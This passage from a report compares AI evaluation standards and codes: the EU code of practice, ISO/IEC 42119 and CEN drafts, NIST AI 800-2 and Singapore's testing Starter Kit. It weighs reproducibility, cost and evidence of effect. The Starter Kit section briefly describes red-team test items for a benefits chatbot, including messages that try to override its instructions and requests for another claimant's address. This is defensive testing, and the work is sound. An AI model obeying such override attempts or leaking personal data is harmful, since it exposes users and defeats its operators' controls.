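The code's definition of reproducibility is too weak for evaluators who suspect a faulty test, because a second team can meet it by rerunning the developer's software, faults included. Singapore's first GSM8K result in the Network's joint test could have met the definition this way. The requirement for internal validity should expose the fault, but only if someone reads the transcripts or builds the test independently.

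The examples of evidence are not compulsory, and the code sets no minimum sample size or number of runs, so two developers could reasonably disagree about whether 40 cyber tasks are enough. Appendix 3 applies to tests of systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it doesn't cover the ordinary benchmark scores in a launch announcement.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would work with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment.

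The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers are only four months old, so there has been little time for a dispute about the quality of an evaluation to be decided. Nobody yet knows how much evidence of external validity the Commission will require.

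### ISO and European standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of standards on testing AI. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The table gives the position at the end of 2025, and drafts may have advanced since.

| Document | Subject | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
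| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | In development |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red-teaming | In development |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Quality of generative systems that answer text prompts with text | In development |
| prEN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Draft, open for public comment from October 2025 |
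| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development |

"TS" means technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing. "prEN" marks a draft European standard. For an evaluator, prEN 18229-2 is probably the most relevant of the European drafts, because the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy in the instructions for use. The Commission originally wanted the European standards by April 2025, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026.

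NIST is trying to speed up international standards work by writing early text for committees to develop. Under its outline for a testing standard, organisations state their objectives, derive requirements from them and only then choose a method. NIST will not control the outcome, since it expects to be one of many participants on ISO's AI committee.

Developers are also trying to influence that text. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, asks for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose systems. It agrees with NIST that methods such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, are often impractical for large models, and that tests of these models usually produce estimates of probability. This is a sound technical reason for separate rules. Separate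 rules would also give the largest developers more influence over how their own products are regulated, since few others have experience testing such models.

### Singapore's Starter Kit

Most of these documents concern models or broad classes of AI system, whereas the benefits agency has one finished product to test. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, wrote its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* for organisations in this position. The kit is voluntary. IMDA's draft of May 2025 covered four risks, which the agency could turn into test items:

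- For hallucination, it checks whether the chatbot invents payment rates or deadlines.
- For undesirable content, it checks whether the chatbot insults an angry claimant or repeats abuse.
- For data disclosure, it asks for another claimant's address.
- For adversarial prompts, it sends messages that try to override the chatbot's instructions.

The Network refers evaluators to the kit for help choosing a metric that fits a business goal. The agency could start quickly with a list of common risks, but it would still have to add risks of its own, such as discouraging eligible people from applying.

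### Five demands compared

In the table, "absent" means that no practice, section or rule deals specifically with the demand, even if the text touches on it.

| Document | Clear objectives | Reproducibility | Generalisable results | Plain-language reporting | Languages and cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Required | Absent, though suppliers must keep test reports | Required | Required in the buyer's instructions | Absent, though data must suit the place of use |
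| EU code, safety chapter | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Absent |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Advised | Advised | Advised | Absent | Absent |
| The Network's principles | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| The Network's July guidance | Advised | Advised | Advised | Absent | Absent |

Only the Network's principles cover all five demands, but they have no legal force and are the least detailed. An evaluator could satisfy the EU code with an English-only test and a report that a minister couldn't follow. These omissions matter less for a test of whether a model could help build a weapon, because specialists will read the results. They matter much more for a public service, where users may speak Somali and managers may not know what a confidence interval is.

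### Whether to set standards now

Benchmarks can go out of date faster than committees can write standards. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and the replacement it recommended after about five months. ISO standards typically take around three years to develop. If a committee had named SWE-bench Verified in a standard, developers might still be reporting scores that partly reflect memorised answers. A standard can avoid this by requiring evaluators to check for contamination and letting them choose the benchmark.

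Cost is a harder problem to solve. The eight-week test in the previous section would take four people 160 working days in total. At an illustrative rate of £600 a day, that is £96,000, or 4.8% of annual revenue for a company that earns £2 million and about 0.005% for one that earns £2 billion. Large firms can also pay staff to sit on the committees. A requirement that seems modest to them may keep a small competitor out of the market.

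In its comments on NIST's outline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce favours voluntary standards because companies can adapt them as the technology changes. Businesses have an interest in avoiding binding rules, but rapid change is a real difficulty. However, most evaluators have not made the effort that voluntary standards rely on, as the audit of published results by Reuel and colleagues showed. Without the settings needed to rerun an evaluation, a small company with a better model can't prove that its rival's higher score came from a larger token limit.

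Common rules for what evaluators record are easier to justify than common rules for how they test. Recording the model version, token limit and extraction rule takes little effort once software does it automatically, and the record remains useful even if the benchmark turns out to be flawed. Requirements for weeks of testing or outside evaluators are far more expensive to meet, so regulators have more reason to reserve them for models and uses that could cause serious harm.

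### Evidence that practice has changed

So far, these documents have most clearly influenced one another. The Network built its July guidance on AI 800-2, and ISED, the Canadian department, cites both as consistent with its advice on disclosure. NIST wrote that the Network's February consensus reflects many of its own efforts, including the draft. This shows officials in several countries are converging on similar advice, but it isn't evidence that evaluators run their tests differently. Nor do the documents independently confirm each other.

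The EU code is more likely to have changed what developers do, because a law backs it. But outsiders can't see most of the evidence, because signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

NIST has begun to consider how to measure the effect of standards. GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a proposal to use a "theory of change", which lists the steps that should lead from a standard to its intended results, so that researchers can check each one. For AI 800-2, the steps might be that evaluators read the draft, record more settings, and then produce results that other teams can repeat, but citations are evidence only of the first step.

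Researchers could test the second step by comparing model reports from before and after a document appeared. As an invented example, suppose the share of results with a stated number of runs rose from 20% to 45% among companies that signed the EU code, and from 18% to 35% among those that didn't. Signatories improved by 25 percentage points and the others by 17, so the code might explain about 8 points of the signatories' rise. That estimate could be too high, since companies already planning to improve may have been more willing to sign. To test the third step, an outside team would have to rerun a sample of the tests and see whether the newer ones were easier to reproduce.
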